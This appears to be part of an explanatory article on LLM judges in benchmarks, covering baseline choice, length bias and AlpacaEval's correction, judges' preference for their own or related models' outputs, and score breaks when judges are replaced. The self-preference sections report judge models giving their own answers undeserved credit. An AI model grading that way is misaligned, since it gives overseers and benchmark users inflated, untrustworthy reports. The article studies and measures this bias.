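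The choice of baseline mattered at least as much as the choice of judge. Switching from the worst baseline to the best raised the correlation with Chatbot Arena's human ranking by 0.18 to 0.31, depending on the judge. Switching from the worst judge to the best raised it by 0.18 when every model was compared with every other. All five judges were open-weight models, so the result may not hold exactly for GPT-4.1 or Gemini 2.5.

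Arena-Hard v2.0 seems to use o3-mini as its baseline, since that model scores exactly 50 in Wizwand's list of published results, *Chatbot Evaluation on ArenaHard v2*. This was a good choice for models from early 2025. But Don-Yehiya and colleagues stress that a baseline works best when it is about as strong as the models being compared with it, so it has to change as they improve.

### Differences that one judge cannot settle

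Adding questions does not average out a judge's favouritism, so Anand estimated a limit of 0.798 for one current judge on MT-Bench, just short of the target of 0.8 (95 per cent interval 0.68 to 0.87). With MT-Bench's own template and a somewhat different set of judges, one analysis gave a limit of 0.804, which meant one judge could reach the target with 860 questions. A second analysis used only the systems, questions and judges common to both templates. It again gave a limit of 0.798, which put the target out of reach. The small benefit of extra questions matters more than whether the limit is just above or just below 0.8.

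Adding judges helps much more than adding questions. Averaging the ratings of *k* judges divides the variation due to their favourites by *k*, so a second judge would raise the limit from 0.798 to about 0.89. For a lower target of 0.75 with MT-Bench's template, two judges with 30 questions did as well as one judge with 77.

Pairwise comparison had a much higher limit in Anand's tests, but small gaps were still hard to detect. When one judge compared each pair of answers in both orders, the smallest difference it could reliably detect was 10.1 points of win rate for a benchmark with Arena-Hard's original 500 prompts and 9.8 for one with AlpacaEval's 805. Anand collected 53 win-rate improvements from published papers. The median was 7.0 points, and 37 were too small to detect reliably. This comparison is rough, because Anand measured the minimum with a different baseline and only 11 systems.

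LMSYS calculated Arena-Hard's published margins of error, which are only about 2 points, by resampling the verdicts of one judge. They therefore measure how much a score might change with other prompts, but not with another judge. The separability figures have the same limitation.

### When every summary gets nearly full marks

In *Preserving What Matters*, Fahimi, Pottanigari and colleagues (2026) found that scores bunched together when they were choosing a model to summarise documents. A judge rated summaries by five models from 1 to 10 on three public collections of papers, reports and patents. Every model averaged at least 9.97 for avoiding made-up content. In the overall ratings, the best and worst models were at most 0.41 points apart on any collection.

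The researchers then replaced the general ratings with a checklist. GPT-4.1 extracted facts, questions and details about people, organisations and products from each source document, and checked how many each summary preserved. On 445 contracts, the share of details preserved ranged from 0.14 for GPT-4o to 0.46 for GPT-4.1 mini, while all eight models scored 1.00, after rounding, for avoiding made-up content.

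Part of the original bunching probably reflected real similarity between the contract summaries, which contained little made-up content. When GPT-4.1 checked them fact by fact, it found 95 to 100 per cent of the facts accurate for every model. GPT-4o had the lowest general rating for completeness, so the general ratings had also picked up some of the omissions. The checklist made these differences easier to see, but the researchers did not test whether people preferred the summaries that scored higher on it.

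A wider spread can even come from the judge's mistake. When the models had to summarise several related documents in 100 words, the judge's ratings for avoiding made-up content fell by about 5 points on average, to between 3.6 and 7.0. Fahimi and colleagues found that the judge was treating facts left out to save space as made-up content.

### Long answers and AlpacaEval's correction

A judge that favours long answers can also make a weak model look as good as a strong one. In a July 2024 snapshot that Klu preserves, Claude 3 Opus had an AlpacaEval win rate of 29.1 per cent and the much weaker Yi 34B Chat had 29.7 per cent. After a correction for length, Claude 3 Opus scored 40.5 and Yi 34B Chat scored 27.2.

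People are also biased towards longer answers. In the human data used to test AlpacaEval's judges, people chose the longer of two answers 64 per cent of the time when the lengths differed noticeably, and AlpacaEval's original GPT-4 judge did so 68 per cent of the time. A rule that always picks the longest answer agreed with the majority of people 62 per cent of the time, compared with 66 per cent for a single person. A judge could therefore do well on this test largely by preferring longer answers.

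Developers can exploit this preference just by changing a model's instructions. Dubois and colleagues told GPT-4 Turbo to answer in as much detail as possible, and its win rate against its own ordinary answers rose from 50 to 64.3 per cent. When they told it to be concise, the win rate fell to 22.9 per cent.

Their correction estimates what the judge would have preferred if both answers had been equally long. It fits the following equation to the judge's verdicts, where *P* is the probability that the judge prefers model *m* to baseline *b* on instruction *x*:

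$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = (\theta_m - \theta_b) + \phi\,\tanh\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{s}\right) + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x$$

The first term is the general difference in quality between the two models. In the second term, Δ is the difference in length between the two answers, *s* is the typical size of such differences, and φ is the strength of the length effect. The tanh function levels off, so an answer that is already much longer gains little from further padding. The third term adjusts for how hard each instruction is for the baseline.

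After fitting the equation, the program sets Δ to zero, recalculates *P* for each of the 805 instructions and averages the results. A baseline compared with itself still gets exactly 50 per cent. The researchers also slightly limit the size of φ. Otherwise, a developer could cut a model's worst answers short, and the correction would treat their low scores as an effect of length.

With the correction, GPT-4 Turbo's win rate varied only from 41.9 per cent with concise answers to 51.6 per cent with detailed ones. The win rate of the June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose answers were just over half as long as the baseline's, rose from 15.8 to 30.2 per cent, and the model gained 20 places. The rank correlation with Chatbot Arena increased from 0.94 to 0.98.

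However, some long answers are better because they contain more useful detail, and the correction can't fully separate that detail from padding. When LMSYS told GPT-3.5 Turbo to be "chatty", its answers got longer but its Arena-Hard score hardly changed, from 23.2 to 23.9. When LMSYS asked for thorough explanations, the score rose to 29.9. This suggests the judge's scores depended on content as well as length.

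Arena-Hard later added a similar correction that also covers formatting, such as headings and lists. In November 2024, this correction lowered o1-mini's score from 92.0 to 79.3 and moved the model from first place to fourth, behind o1-preview and two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

### Is it the judge or the prompts?

MT-Bench and Arena-Hard differ in their prompts, their kind of verdict and the number of verdicts, so the jump in separability from 22.6 to 87.4 per cent cannot be attributed to any one of these differences. LMSYS also ran tests that changed one thing at a time. With the same judge, GPT-4's lead over Llama grew as the prompts met more of the seven criteria, so the choice of prompts alone can spread scores out. With the same prompts, replacing GPT-4 Turbo with Claude 3 Opus as the judge lowered separability by less than 4 points. The choice between these two judges therefore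 made little difference to the bunching, though both could have missed the same things.

To show that the judge causes the bunching, researchers would need experts to grade the same answers to the same prompts without knowing which model wrote which. If the experts consistently preferred one of two models that the judge scored equally, the judge would be missing a real difference, and a better judge should prefer the same model as the experts. If the experts could not separate the models either, the prompts would be too easy or the models equally good at them, and a new judge would not help.

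Such a test would need several experts per answer, because people are inconsistent too. In a matched comparison, Anand found that language-model judges were more consistent with themselves than human experts were.

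## Do judges favour their own outputs or those of related models?

HealthBench and Humanity's Last Exam both use OpenAI judges. If those judges favoured answers from OpenAI's models, those models would look better than they are. A judge shows *self-preference* when it favours its own outputs more than their quality justifies, and *family preference* when it does the same for the outputs of related models, such as those from the same developer.

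A strong model should often prefer its own answers, because they are often better. Suppose three judges each compare 100 of their own answers with a rival's and choose their own 70 times.

| | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own answer really is better | 70 | 40 | 90 |
| Judge chooses its own better answer | 70 | 40 | 68 |
| Judge chooses its own worse answer | 0 | 30 | 2 |
| Raw preference for own answers | 70 | 70 | 70 |
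| Judge bias | 0 | +30 | −20 |

Judge A is always right, judge B gives itself 30 undeserved wins, and judge C underrates its own outputs, yet all three have the same raw preference rate. Even judge B may have no self-preference, since it might accept bad answers from any source just as often.

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) shows that raw figures for a judge's preference for its own family can mislead, because they also reflect the quality of the answers. Judges from four open-weight families (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi) made 9,312 pairwise judgments, and no judge graded text that it had written itself. The Qwen judge supported Qwen's answers 16 points more than the other families' answers, while the Yi judge showed no preference for Yi, but Qwen's answers were the strongest and Yi's the weakest. Qwen and Yi each got 7.6 points more support from their own family's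 judge than from the other three judges (62.0 against 54.4 per cent for Qwen, and 49.7 against 42.1 per cent for Yi).

### Questions with known answers

An answer key can show whether a judge is right to prefer its own answers. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, had 11 judges compare their own answers with those of seven other models on mathematics, factual questions and programming. On the mathematics problems where only one of the two answers was right, Qwen 2.5 72B was correct 96.6 per cent of the time when it chose its own. When its own answer was the wrong one, it still chose it 86 per cent of the time. Both figures can be true because its own answer was rarely the wrong one.

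The 86 per cent may not be self-preference either, because a judge that got a problem wrong may find the same mistake convincing in someone else's answer. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* by replacing the judge's inferior answer with another model's inferior answer to the same question. They counted only the difference between the two results as self-preference. When they repeated four earlier experiments with this control, only about half of the original findings remained statistically significant.

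The control also changed the effect of model size. The table shows Qwen 2.5 judges of different sizes on AlpacaEval, where three other language models decided which answers were inferior.

| Size of judge (billions of parameters) | Preference for own inferior answer (%) | Excess over other models' inferior answers (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49.8 | −0.2 |
| 1.5 | 48.7 | −0.4 |
| 3 | 41.4 | −2.3 |
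| 7 | 37.6 | +4.9 |
| 14 | 24.9 | +9.2 |
| 32 | 22.3 | +11.9 |

The middle column makes larger judges look fairer because the small judges were close to guessing, whoever had written the answer. The larger judges had learned to reject inferior answers, but did so less reliably when the answers were their own.

### Answers of equal quality

For open-ended requests, researchers can look for pairs of equally good answers, so that any consistent preference must have a cause other than quality. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, collected answers by 20 models to 100 AlpacaEval prompts. GPT-5-Chat and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored every answer out of 10, and two answers counted as equal if their average scores differed by no more than 0.25. In one such pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2 Thinking both recommended cleaning a showerhead with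 a bag of vinegar.

Each model then chose between its own answer and an equally good one, with the pair shown in both orders. LongCat-Flash-Chat, from the Chinese company Meituan, picked its own answer both times in 74.1 per cent of pairs, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 19.3 per cent. The researchers then subtracted the rate at which each model picked a designated answer both times when neither answer was its own. After this correction, LongCat's self-preference was +30.7 percentage points and Claude's was −22.9. Eight of the 20 models significantly favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three showed no clear effect.

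Yang and colleagues intended the baseline to remove general preferences, such as one for long answers, but their formula does not do this. It counts each pair of outside answers twice, once with each answer as the designated one, so the baseline is half the share of pairs on which the judge gives the same verdict when the answers are swapped. A judge that favours long answers and also writes them would still appear to prefer its own. The paired answers may also not be exactly equal, because the two scoring models differed by 0.54 points on the average answer, more than twice the permitted gap.

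### One answer before several judges

Researchers don't have to match answers if they give the same answer to several judges. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 clinical questions from practising US doctors. Each model then ranked all the answers to each question, without seeing which model had written each one. On average, a judge ranked its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other seven judges did. All eight judges favoured their own answers, by 0.32 positions (Qwen 3.8 27B) to 2.94 positions (GPT-5.6 Sol).

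This design separates a model's preference for its own answers from how well those answers do overall. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers above 99.4 per cent of its competitors', but the panel also ranked Opus first by a wide margin, and Opus's self-preference was 0.97 positions. Qwen 3.8 27B ranked its own answers above only 18.8 per cent of its competitors', yet placed them slightly higher than the other judges did.

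Showing judges the models' names hardly changed their self-preference. On 200 questions judged both ways, self-preference was 1.15 positions with names and 1.24 without, so hiding the names is a weak safeguard.

*Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found smaller effects in both directions. Compared with the other judges, a Gemma judge gave a smaller Gemma model a win rate 3.8 points higher, and a Llama judge favoured a related model by 2.6 points. A Qwen judge gave a related model a win rate 2.8 points lower than the other judges did.

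When a judge disagrees with outside judges, the outside judges could be the ones who are wrong. The doctors' review of the medical answers was still incomplete. Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues' *PRIMEAPE* (2026), which has 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages, does include human labels. The researchers compared judges with both human annotators and unrelated judges. In nine of 12 combinations of judge and related model, the judge favoured the related model by 5.2 to 11.0 points. When Awuni and colleagues added human verdicts to their analysis of family preference, the effect did not shrink, though the two annotators had agreed on only two thirds of the pairs.

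### Separating strictness from favouritism

A table in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) shows how to separate a judge's favouritism from its strictness and from the quality of the models it grades. In the study, models acted as agents that explain how parts of a neural network work. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 both graded the explanations and gave these accuracy scores.

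| Judge | Score for GPT-5.4 | Score for Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| Gemini 3.1 | 0.67 | 0.90 |

Both judges put Gemini ahead, but each scored its own model slightly higher than the other judge did. The judges' scores for themselves average 0.815 and their scores for each other average 0.760, a difference of 5.5 points. For the quality of the agents' descriptions, the same difference is −1.5 points, so these results show no consistent favouritism.

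With more models, researchers fit the same idea as a regression:

$$y_{ij} = \mu + a_i + b_j + \gamma\,[i=j] + e_{ij}$$

Here *y* is the score that judge *j* gives to model *i*, *a* is the model's general appeal and *b* is the judge's general leniency. The bracketed term equals 1 when the judge is grading its own output and 0 otherwise, so γ is the extra score a judge gives its own work. The last term is random error.

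Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, applied this equation to an earlier experiment in which five models chose between human-written and model-written descriptions of products, academic papers and films. Across 21,828 choices, the own-model premium was 1.9 points, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.8 to 4.6. The design had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a premium of 3.4 points, so it could have missed a smaller one. All the models dated from 2024 or earlier. Żatuchin discloses running a company whose business depends on whether models share one taste.

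The five models' shared preference for GPT-4's product descriptions over human ones was much larger than any extra preference for their own outputs. Each model chose GPT-4's descriptions between 77 and 95 per cent of the time, while people did so 36 per cent of the time.

*CAREBench* (Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2026) used a similar regression on 7,489 verdicts about child safety. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 judged whether answers, including their own, were acceptable. A judge's odds of calling an answer unacceptable were about 30 per cent lower when the answer was its own. If the other judges would reject half of a model's answers, the model itself would reject about 41 per cent.

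The reported p-value is 2 in a billion, but it was calculated as if thousands of verdicts were independent, when only three models judged themselves. Żatuchin ran the same kind of analysis on single choices and also found a highly significant premium. That result was misleading because the results for different pairs of judge and model varied four times as much as the number of choices would predict.

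### Why the results disagree

| Source | What the judges did | Size of the preference |
|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Chose between their own answer and one of similar quality | −22.9 to +30.7 points |
| Awuni and colleagues | Compared answers by related and unrelated models | +3.4 to +8.4 points |
| Żatuchin | Chose between human and model text | +1.9 points, not significant |
| Ansari and colleagues | Ranked eight medical answers | +0.32 to +2.94 positions |
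| Krishna-Kumar and colleagues | Judged whether answers were acceptable | Odds of rejection 30 per cent lower |

Rankings and scores measure different things. A judge that ranks answers must order even those that are almost equally good, so a slight preference can move an answer several places. In the medical experiment, GPT-5.6 Terra ranked its own answers 2.22 positions higher than the other judges did, but scored them 0.75 points lower on a five-point scale. This could happen if Terra gave low scores to every model's answers.

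Żatuchin's data could also miss a judge's slight preference for its own writing over another model's, because judges compared each model's text only with human text. For example, a judge might choose both its own text and GPT-4's over the human version, even if it slightly preferred its own.

Taste probably has more influence where quality is harder to define. In PRIMEAPE, the average preference was 5.7 points for overall quality and 5.3 for how natural an answer sounded, but only 1.7 for safety, where the annotators usually declared a tie.

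Much of the disagreement also seems to reflect real differences between judges. Yang and colleagues used a single procedure and found that some judges favoured their own outputs while others were biased against them, so no standard discount would correct every judge. Anyone adjusting a score for self-preference has to measure it for that judge and that kind of task.

### Where the preference might come from

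One proposed cause is self-recognition, in which a judge identifies its own writing and rewards it. Żatuchin cites an experiment by Panickssery and colleagues that linked self-recognition to self-preference in news summaries, but also two later papers that found no consistent self-recognition across ten models. By Żatuchin's account, *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found that labelling an answer as the judge's own was enough to change its score. The medical judges' preference barely changed when they saw names, so explicit recognition cannot explain most of it.

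Familiarity has better support. A language model assigns a probability to each successive piece of a text, and text with high probabilities has low *perplexity*. Awuni and colleagues found that judges typically gave each piece a probability of about 50 per cent in answers from their own family and 25 per cent in other answers. Controlling for this difference in their regression reduced the family effect by 61 per cent. This does not prove that familiarity causes the preference, because a model might favour some other quality both when it writes and when it judges.

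A judge can also favour its own or related models' outputs because of shared errors rather than style, since it tends to accept the mistakes it would make itself. Awuni and colleagues cite work by Goel and colleagues showing that judges favour models that function like themselves, and models from different companies can be similar in this way. In PRIMEAPE, judges from the same family agreed with each other barely more than unrelated judges did (kappa of 0.30 versus 0.29). Sharing a developer is therefore a rough guide to whether models share errors.

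A judge may also favour a model that learned from its outputs. Developers often train a "student" model on text from a stronger one, and the student can pick up the stronger model's habits. Researchers call the student's resulting advantage *preference leakage*. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) cites evidence that judges prefer such students, and warns against treating a judge's approval of a related model as independent confirmation. The relationship can be hard to detect, because the student may come from a different developer and the public may not know what was in its training data.

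### How a family premium changes a trend

Suppose a model from developer X judges three successive releases from X and three from a rival, Y. The judge scores Y's releases accurately but can add points to X's. The last two rows show X's scores if the judge adds 3 points to every release, and if it adds 6, then 2, then 0 as X's new models become less like the judge.

| | First release | Second release | Third release |
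|---|---|---|---|
| Y, true and measured score | 52 | 62 | 72 |
| X, true score | 50 | 60 | 70 |
| X, measured with a constant premium | 53 | 63 | 73 |
| X, measured with a falling premium | 56 | 62 | 70 |

The constant premium leaves X's growth unchanged at 20 points, but X appears to lead by 1 point when it is really 2 behind. With the falling premium, X appears to gain only 14 points, in steps of 6 and 8 instead of 10 and 10, and to lose a lead that it never had. Its progress therefore looks slower than it was and seems to be speeding up. If X instead trained each new model on more of the judge's outputs, the premium could grow and exaggerate its progress.

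Premiums vary within a model family. In PRIMEAPE, GPT-4o-mini favoured its own answers by 10.0 points but marked down those of the older GPT-4 by 7.0, while GPT-5 favoured GPT-4's answers by 11.0. Language may explain part of this variation, because the GPT-4 answers were in English and GPT-4o-mini wrote the answers in other languages.

Favouritism can distort a trend even when it stays constant. In CAREBench, it lowers the odds of rejection by a constant factor, so its effect in percentage points shrinks as models improve. If a model's failure rate among neutral judges fell by 40 points, from 50 to 10 per cent, the rate from its own judge would fall by only about 34 points, from 41 to 7 per cent.

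These preferences are large enough to change rankings. Awuni and colleagues found an average family preference of 6.7 points, which is larger than eight of the nine gaps between neighbouring models in AlpacaEval's top ten. The two measures are not identical, so this compares only their scale.

### Should a judge grade its own family?

The simplest rule is to exclude judges from grading related models. This removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but different judges then grade different models, and some judges are stricter than others.

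Barring judges from grading their own outputs can distort a comparison, as the scores for agents' descriptions in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* show. When both judges, Gemini and GPT-5.4, graded every agent, Claude and Gemini tied at 0.635 and GPT-5.4 scored 0.53. If neither judge graded itself, Gemini would score 0.60 and GPT-5.4 would score 0.58. Gemini would fall behind Claude and lose most of its lead over GPT-5.4, mainly because Gemini is the more lenient judge. The benchmark's operator would have to correct for strictness, for instance with the regression above. The researchers avoided the problem by having both judges grade every example and using the lower score.

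*LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) recommends another rule, which is to reserve a model family for judging and never evaluate it. The same judge then scores every model in the benchmark. But the benchmark can't report a score for the reserved family, which is a serious loss if that family includes one of the leading models. The paper also warns that overlapping training data may let the bias persist. Neither rule stops a judge from favouring another company's model that learned from the judge's outputs, or removes a preference that all the judges share.

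On a win-rate benchmark, the rule also has to cover the baseline. AlpacaEval 2.0 uses GPT-4 Turbo as both judge and baseline, so the judge's own answer appears in every comparison. If GPT-4 Turbo favours its own answers, every other model's win rate is too low, and an equally good model will score below 50 per cent.

Combining several judges reduces the effect of one judge's favouritism, but a panel can still be unbalanced. When one judge in Awuni and colleagues' panel came from the same family as one of the two models being compared, 18.5 per cent of outcomes differed from those of a balanced panel. Operators can check whether their results depend on a particular judge. Claude Opus 4.6's judgements carry 70 per cent of the weight in CAREBench, so Krishna-Kumar and colleagues recalculated the failure rates without them. Claude Opus 4.6 still had one of the lower failure rates among the models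 evaluated.

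## What happens to a trend when the judge is replaced partway?

If a benchmark stays in use for years, its operator may replace the judge. Scores can then jump even if the evaluated models have not improved, and a chart of the scores alone doesn't show how much of the jump is progress.

### Why operators change judges

Researchers sometimes lose access to a judge partway through a study. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 models grade student essays through Amazon's cloud platform. Claude Sonnet 4 graded the Portuguese essays, but its provider then classed it as a legacy model and cut off access before it could grade the English ones. Sunkavalli had to finish the study without it.

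Another reason to replace a judge is cost. The documentation for AlpacaEval compares judges on about 650 instructions for which four people had chosen the better answer. Its original GPT-4 judge agreed with the majority choice 69.2 per cent of the time and cost $13.60 per 1,000 comparisons, while a GPT-4 Turbo judge agreed 68.1 per cent of the time and cost $5.50. Operators may also switch because they expect a newer model to make fewer mistakes.

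Keeping an old judge has drawbacks too. Its measured error rates go out of date as the evaluated models change, and if its provider withdraws it without notice, the operator can't run the old and new judges side by side. A provider can also change a model without changing its name. To catch this, Sunkavalli had every judge regrade the same 12 essays at intervals. Operators can avoid withdrawals and unannounced changes by using an open-weight judge, since they can store its files and run it themselves.

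### New judges for AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard

AlpacaEval 2.0, released on 3 January 2024, changed the judge, its prompt and the baseline. It also replaced each simple win or loss with the probability that the judge preferred an answer. The stated reasons were a harder comparison and a better, cheaper judge.

The stronger baseline must account for most of the fall in win rates between the two versions, but it doesn't seem to explain all of it. By the Bradley–Terry formula, the old win rates imply that GPT-4 would beat Alpaca 7B in 98 per cent of direct comparisons, and the new ones imply 92 per cent. A change of baseline should not affect this figure, so either the new way of judging narrowed the gap or the formula fits these data poorly. Separating the effects would require running the old judge with the new baseline and the new judge with the old baseline.

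The second version of Arena-Hard replaced the questions as well as the judge and the baseline. A model's scores on the two versions therefore can't be compared directly, and the only way to connect them is to run a range of models on both. Even two scores from the second version may not be comparable. Code posted on GitHub (2026) for running it uses o3-mini as both baseline and judge, whereas the benchmark's own judges are GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5.

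An experiment on the first version shows the effect of the judge alone. LMSYS kept the questions, answers and baseline the same and replaced GPT-4 Turbo with Claude 3 Opus as the judge. These are six of the nine models it compared.

| Evaluated model | Score from GPT-4 Turbo | Score from Claude 3 Opus | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (January 2024) | 78.0 | 76.3 | −1.7 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 60.4 | 71.8 | +11.4 |
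| Claude 3 Sonnet | 46.8 | 63.6 | +16.8 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 37.9 | 30.6 | −7.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (June 2023) | 24.8 | 34.7 | +9.9 |
| Yi 34B Chat | 23.1 | 46.6 | +23.5 |

If the benchmark had switched judges from GPT-4 Turbo to Claude after grading GPT-4 and before grading Yi, Yi would have appeared 9 points better than GPT-4 (46.6 against 37.9). When grading both models, GPT-4 Turbo put Yi 15 points behind GPT-4, while Claude put it 16 points ahead. Claude's scores for the nine models were 11 points higher on average, but subtracting 11 from each would not recover GPT-4 Turbo's scores, because the individual differences ranged from −7 to +24.

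LMSYS read through examples where the judges disagreed. Claude tended not to rate one answer much better than another, and it sometimes missed small mistakes in code and mathematics or didn't penalize them. On a few prompts, the judges seemed to apply different criteria. For one coding question, Claude might prefer the most educational answer and GPT-4 Turbo the most practical one.

### Three kinds of change

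Claude and GPT-4 Turbo come from different companies, so their disagreement isn't surprising. Replacing a judge with the next version of the same model sounds much safer. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) tested this with 348 research proposals based on machine-learning papers submitted to conferences between 2022 and 2026. Human reviewers had already assessed the papers. Three pairs of open-weight judges scored the same proposals with the same prompt: Qwen 3.5 and 3.6, Gemma 3 and 4, and Mistral Small 3.1 and 3.2.

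The researchers describe a judge's score for a proposal *x* as

$$s(x) = g\big(w \cdot z(x) + b\big)$$

Here *z*(*x*) is a list of the judge's opinions of the proposal, for instance of its soundness and novelty, and *w* is the weight given to each. The number *b* is the judge's general leniency, and *g* converts the total into a score. A new version can differ in three ways:

- A change in *b* moves the scale's *origin*. Every proposal's total goes up or down by the same amount.
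- A change in the balance of the weights *w* alters the *order*, so that some proposals overtake others.
- If *g* becomes nearly flat, the judge loses *resolution* and gives good and bad proposals almost the same score.

The three replacements mainly showed different kinds of change. The researchers set aside 48 of the proposals as a test set, and the table covers the rest (220 for Qwen and Gemma, 300 for Mistral). Kendall's τ measures how well the old and new rankings agree, with 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones.

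| New judge | Average change in score (standard deviations) | Kendall's τ | Share of top 30% that changed (%) | Pairs of proposals tied (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6 | +0.33 | 0.61 | 37 | 18 |
| Gemma 4 | −0.11 | 0.51 | 39 | 26 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | +0.45 | 0.18 | 59 | 86 |

Qwen 3.6 was about a third of a standard deviation more lenient than its predecessor, both on the test set and on the other proposals. Zhang and Yang classify this as mainly a change of origin.

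Gemma's average score barely changed between versions, and the interval around the change includes zero. But that average combines two large shifts in opposite directions. The new version scored the third of proposals that human reviewers had rated lowest 0.80 standard deviations lower than the old version did, and it scored the highest-rated third 0.43 standard deviations higher.

A change like Gemma's could badly distort a trend. Suppose early models write answers like the weak proposals and later models write answers like the strong ones. The measured gain would be *G* if the old judge graded both groups and *G* + 1.23 if the new judge did. If the old judge graded the early models and the new judge graded the later ones, the measured gain would be *G* + 0.43, which differs from the gain measured with either judge alone.

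Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93 per cent of the 300 proposals the same score. If an automated system used it to pick the best 30 per cent, 59 per cent of the resulting list would differ from the old judge's. The model still wrote specific comments on each proposal, and when the researchers asked it only to list defects, it found more in the deliberately flawed proposals than in the sound ones. The failure was in converting its assessment into a score. Rewording the prompt restored part of the spread in scores. On a separate set of 48 pieces of code, the same judge used the scale normally, though it was far more lenient than its predecessor. So an operator can't check a new judge on one benchmark and assume that it will work on another.

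Some of these differences are random, because a judge may give a different score when it reads the same proposal again. The researchers therefore ran every version twice. On the second run, the old Mistral judge replaced 38 per cent of the proposals in its top 30 per cent. Switching versions changed more of the selection than rerunning the same version did, by 12 percentage points for Qwen, 35 for Gemma and 14 for Mistral.

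The newer judges might have known more about the research. To test this, Zhang and Yang gave the old and new versions of Qwen and Gemma the same short list of facts about each proposal. The gap between versions barely narrowed, and lists of irrelevant facts had at least as much effect. The relevant lists contained little about the proposals' defects, so lists written by experts might have more effect.

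Two of the three new versions were more lenient on average, so a newer judge is not necessarily stricter. In smaller tests of commercial models on the 48-proposal test set, GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4 by 0.45 standard deviations, while DeepSeek's V4 Pro was more lenient than the cheaper V4 Flash by 0.42.

### What recalibration can repair

Recalibration means finding a rule that converts one judge's scores into the other's. Such a rule exists if the two scales differ only in their zero point, because two proposals with the same old score still have the same new score. The operator can measure the shift on a sample of proposals and apply it to the rest.

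No formula can convert old scores to new ones if the new judge ranks work differently. Suppose one proposal gets 8 for soundness and 4 for novelty, and another gets 4 and 8. An old judge that weighs the two equally scores both proposals 6. A new judge that gives soundness three quarters of the weight scores them 7 and 5. A formula that uses only the old scores can't turn 6 into 7 for the first proposal and 5 for the second.

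Lost resolution is just as hard to repair. If the new judge scores nearly everything 7, a 7 could correspond to almost any old score. An operator could make the two series agree by converting the old scores to 7 as well, but then neither series would contain any information.

The results fit this reasoning fairly well. A straight-line conversion fitted to a random sample of 40 proposals typically removed about three quarters of Qwen's average shift, while one fitted to 80 typically removed only a quarter of Gemma's. Even with Qwen, the conversion was almost useless for single proposals. A line fitted to all 220 removed less than 8 per cent of the variation in how far individual scores had moved. Recalibrating Qwen may therefore be good enough for an average over many answers, but not for picking the best proposals.

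The sample also has to resemble the material the operator wants to convert. On the 48-proposal test set, the old Gemma judge gave only scores from 6 to 8, too narrow a range to fit a reliable line. The resulting conversion multiplied the average gap between versions by more than 13.

The ranking can also change because the new judge is better. Of the six judges, Gemma 4 tracked the human reviewers' soundness ratings best, with a rank correlation of 0.59, while the others were between 0.29 and 0.35. A good replacement may therefore produce results that are inconsistent with the old series because the old ranking was poor.

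### New versions that graded differently but no better

In Sunkavalli's study, 12 judges graded the same 977 practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Differences in average score between judges therefore come entirely from the judges.

| Old judge | New judge | Change in average score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +45 |
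| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | −19 |
| Amazon Nova Lite | Amazon Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

All five changes were larger than chance would explain, and the largest was 13 per cent of the scale. If a school had switched graders from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 between two years, its students would have appeared to get much worse even if their writing had stayed the same.

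The direction of the shift was unpredictable even within one family, as the Sonnet judges became more lenient and then much stricter. Nova 2 Lite's average score was closer to the human graders' average than its predecessor's was, while Sonnet 4.6's was further away. The usual check, correlation with human scores, would not have revealed that Sonnet 4.6 was much stricter than Sonnet 4.5, because the correlation was 0.53 for Sonnet 4.6 and 0.51 for Sonnet 4.5. All the judges ran on one cloud platform, so Sunkavalli can't say how much of each shift came from the model and how much from the way the platform ran it.

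Operators might accept such a break in exchange for better verdicts. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) tested whether larger or newer judges are more accurate, using four sizes of Qwen3 and four successive releases of MiniMax, from M2 to M2.7. They compared each model with the next size or release on three sets of paired answers with known preferences, which gave 18 comparisons.

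Only two of the 18 comparisons showed a reliable gain, both between the two smallest Qwen models. On LLMBar, a set of response pairs designed to mislead judges, accuracy rose from 46 to 62 per cent between those two models. None of the nine comparisons between MiniMax releases showed a significant difference, and accuracy never differed by more than 2.2 percentage points. These tests could have missed small gains, and MiniMax's developers may have been trying to improve other abilities.

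Two judges with equal accuracy can still give different verdicts. If both are right on 850 of 1,000 pairs but make their mistakes on different pairs, their verdicts differ on 300. If many of those 300 involve the same evaluated model, replacing one judge with the other could change that model's score a lot.

### Joining two series

A *frozen comparison set* is a collection of stored answers that both the old and the new judge score. Suppose the old judge graded models A, B and C, and the new judge gives their successor, D, a score of 69. The operator then has the new judge grade the stored answers from A, B and C. The table shows two possible results.

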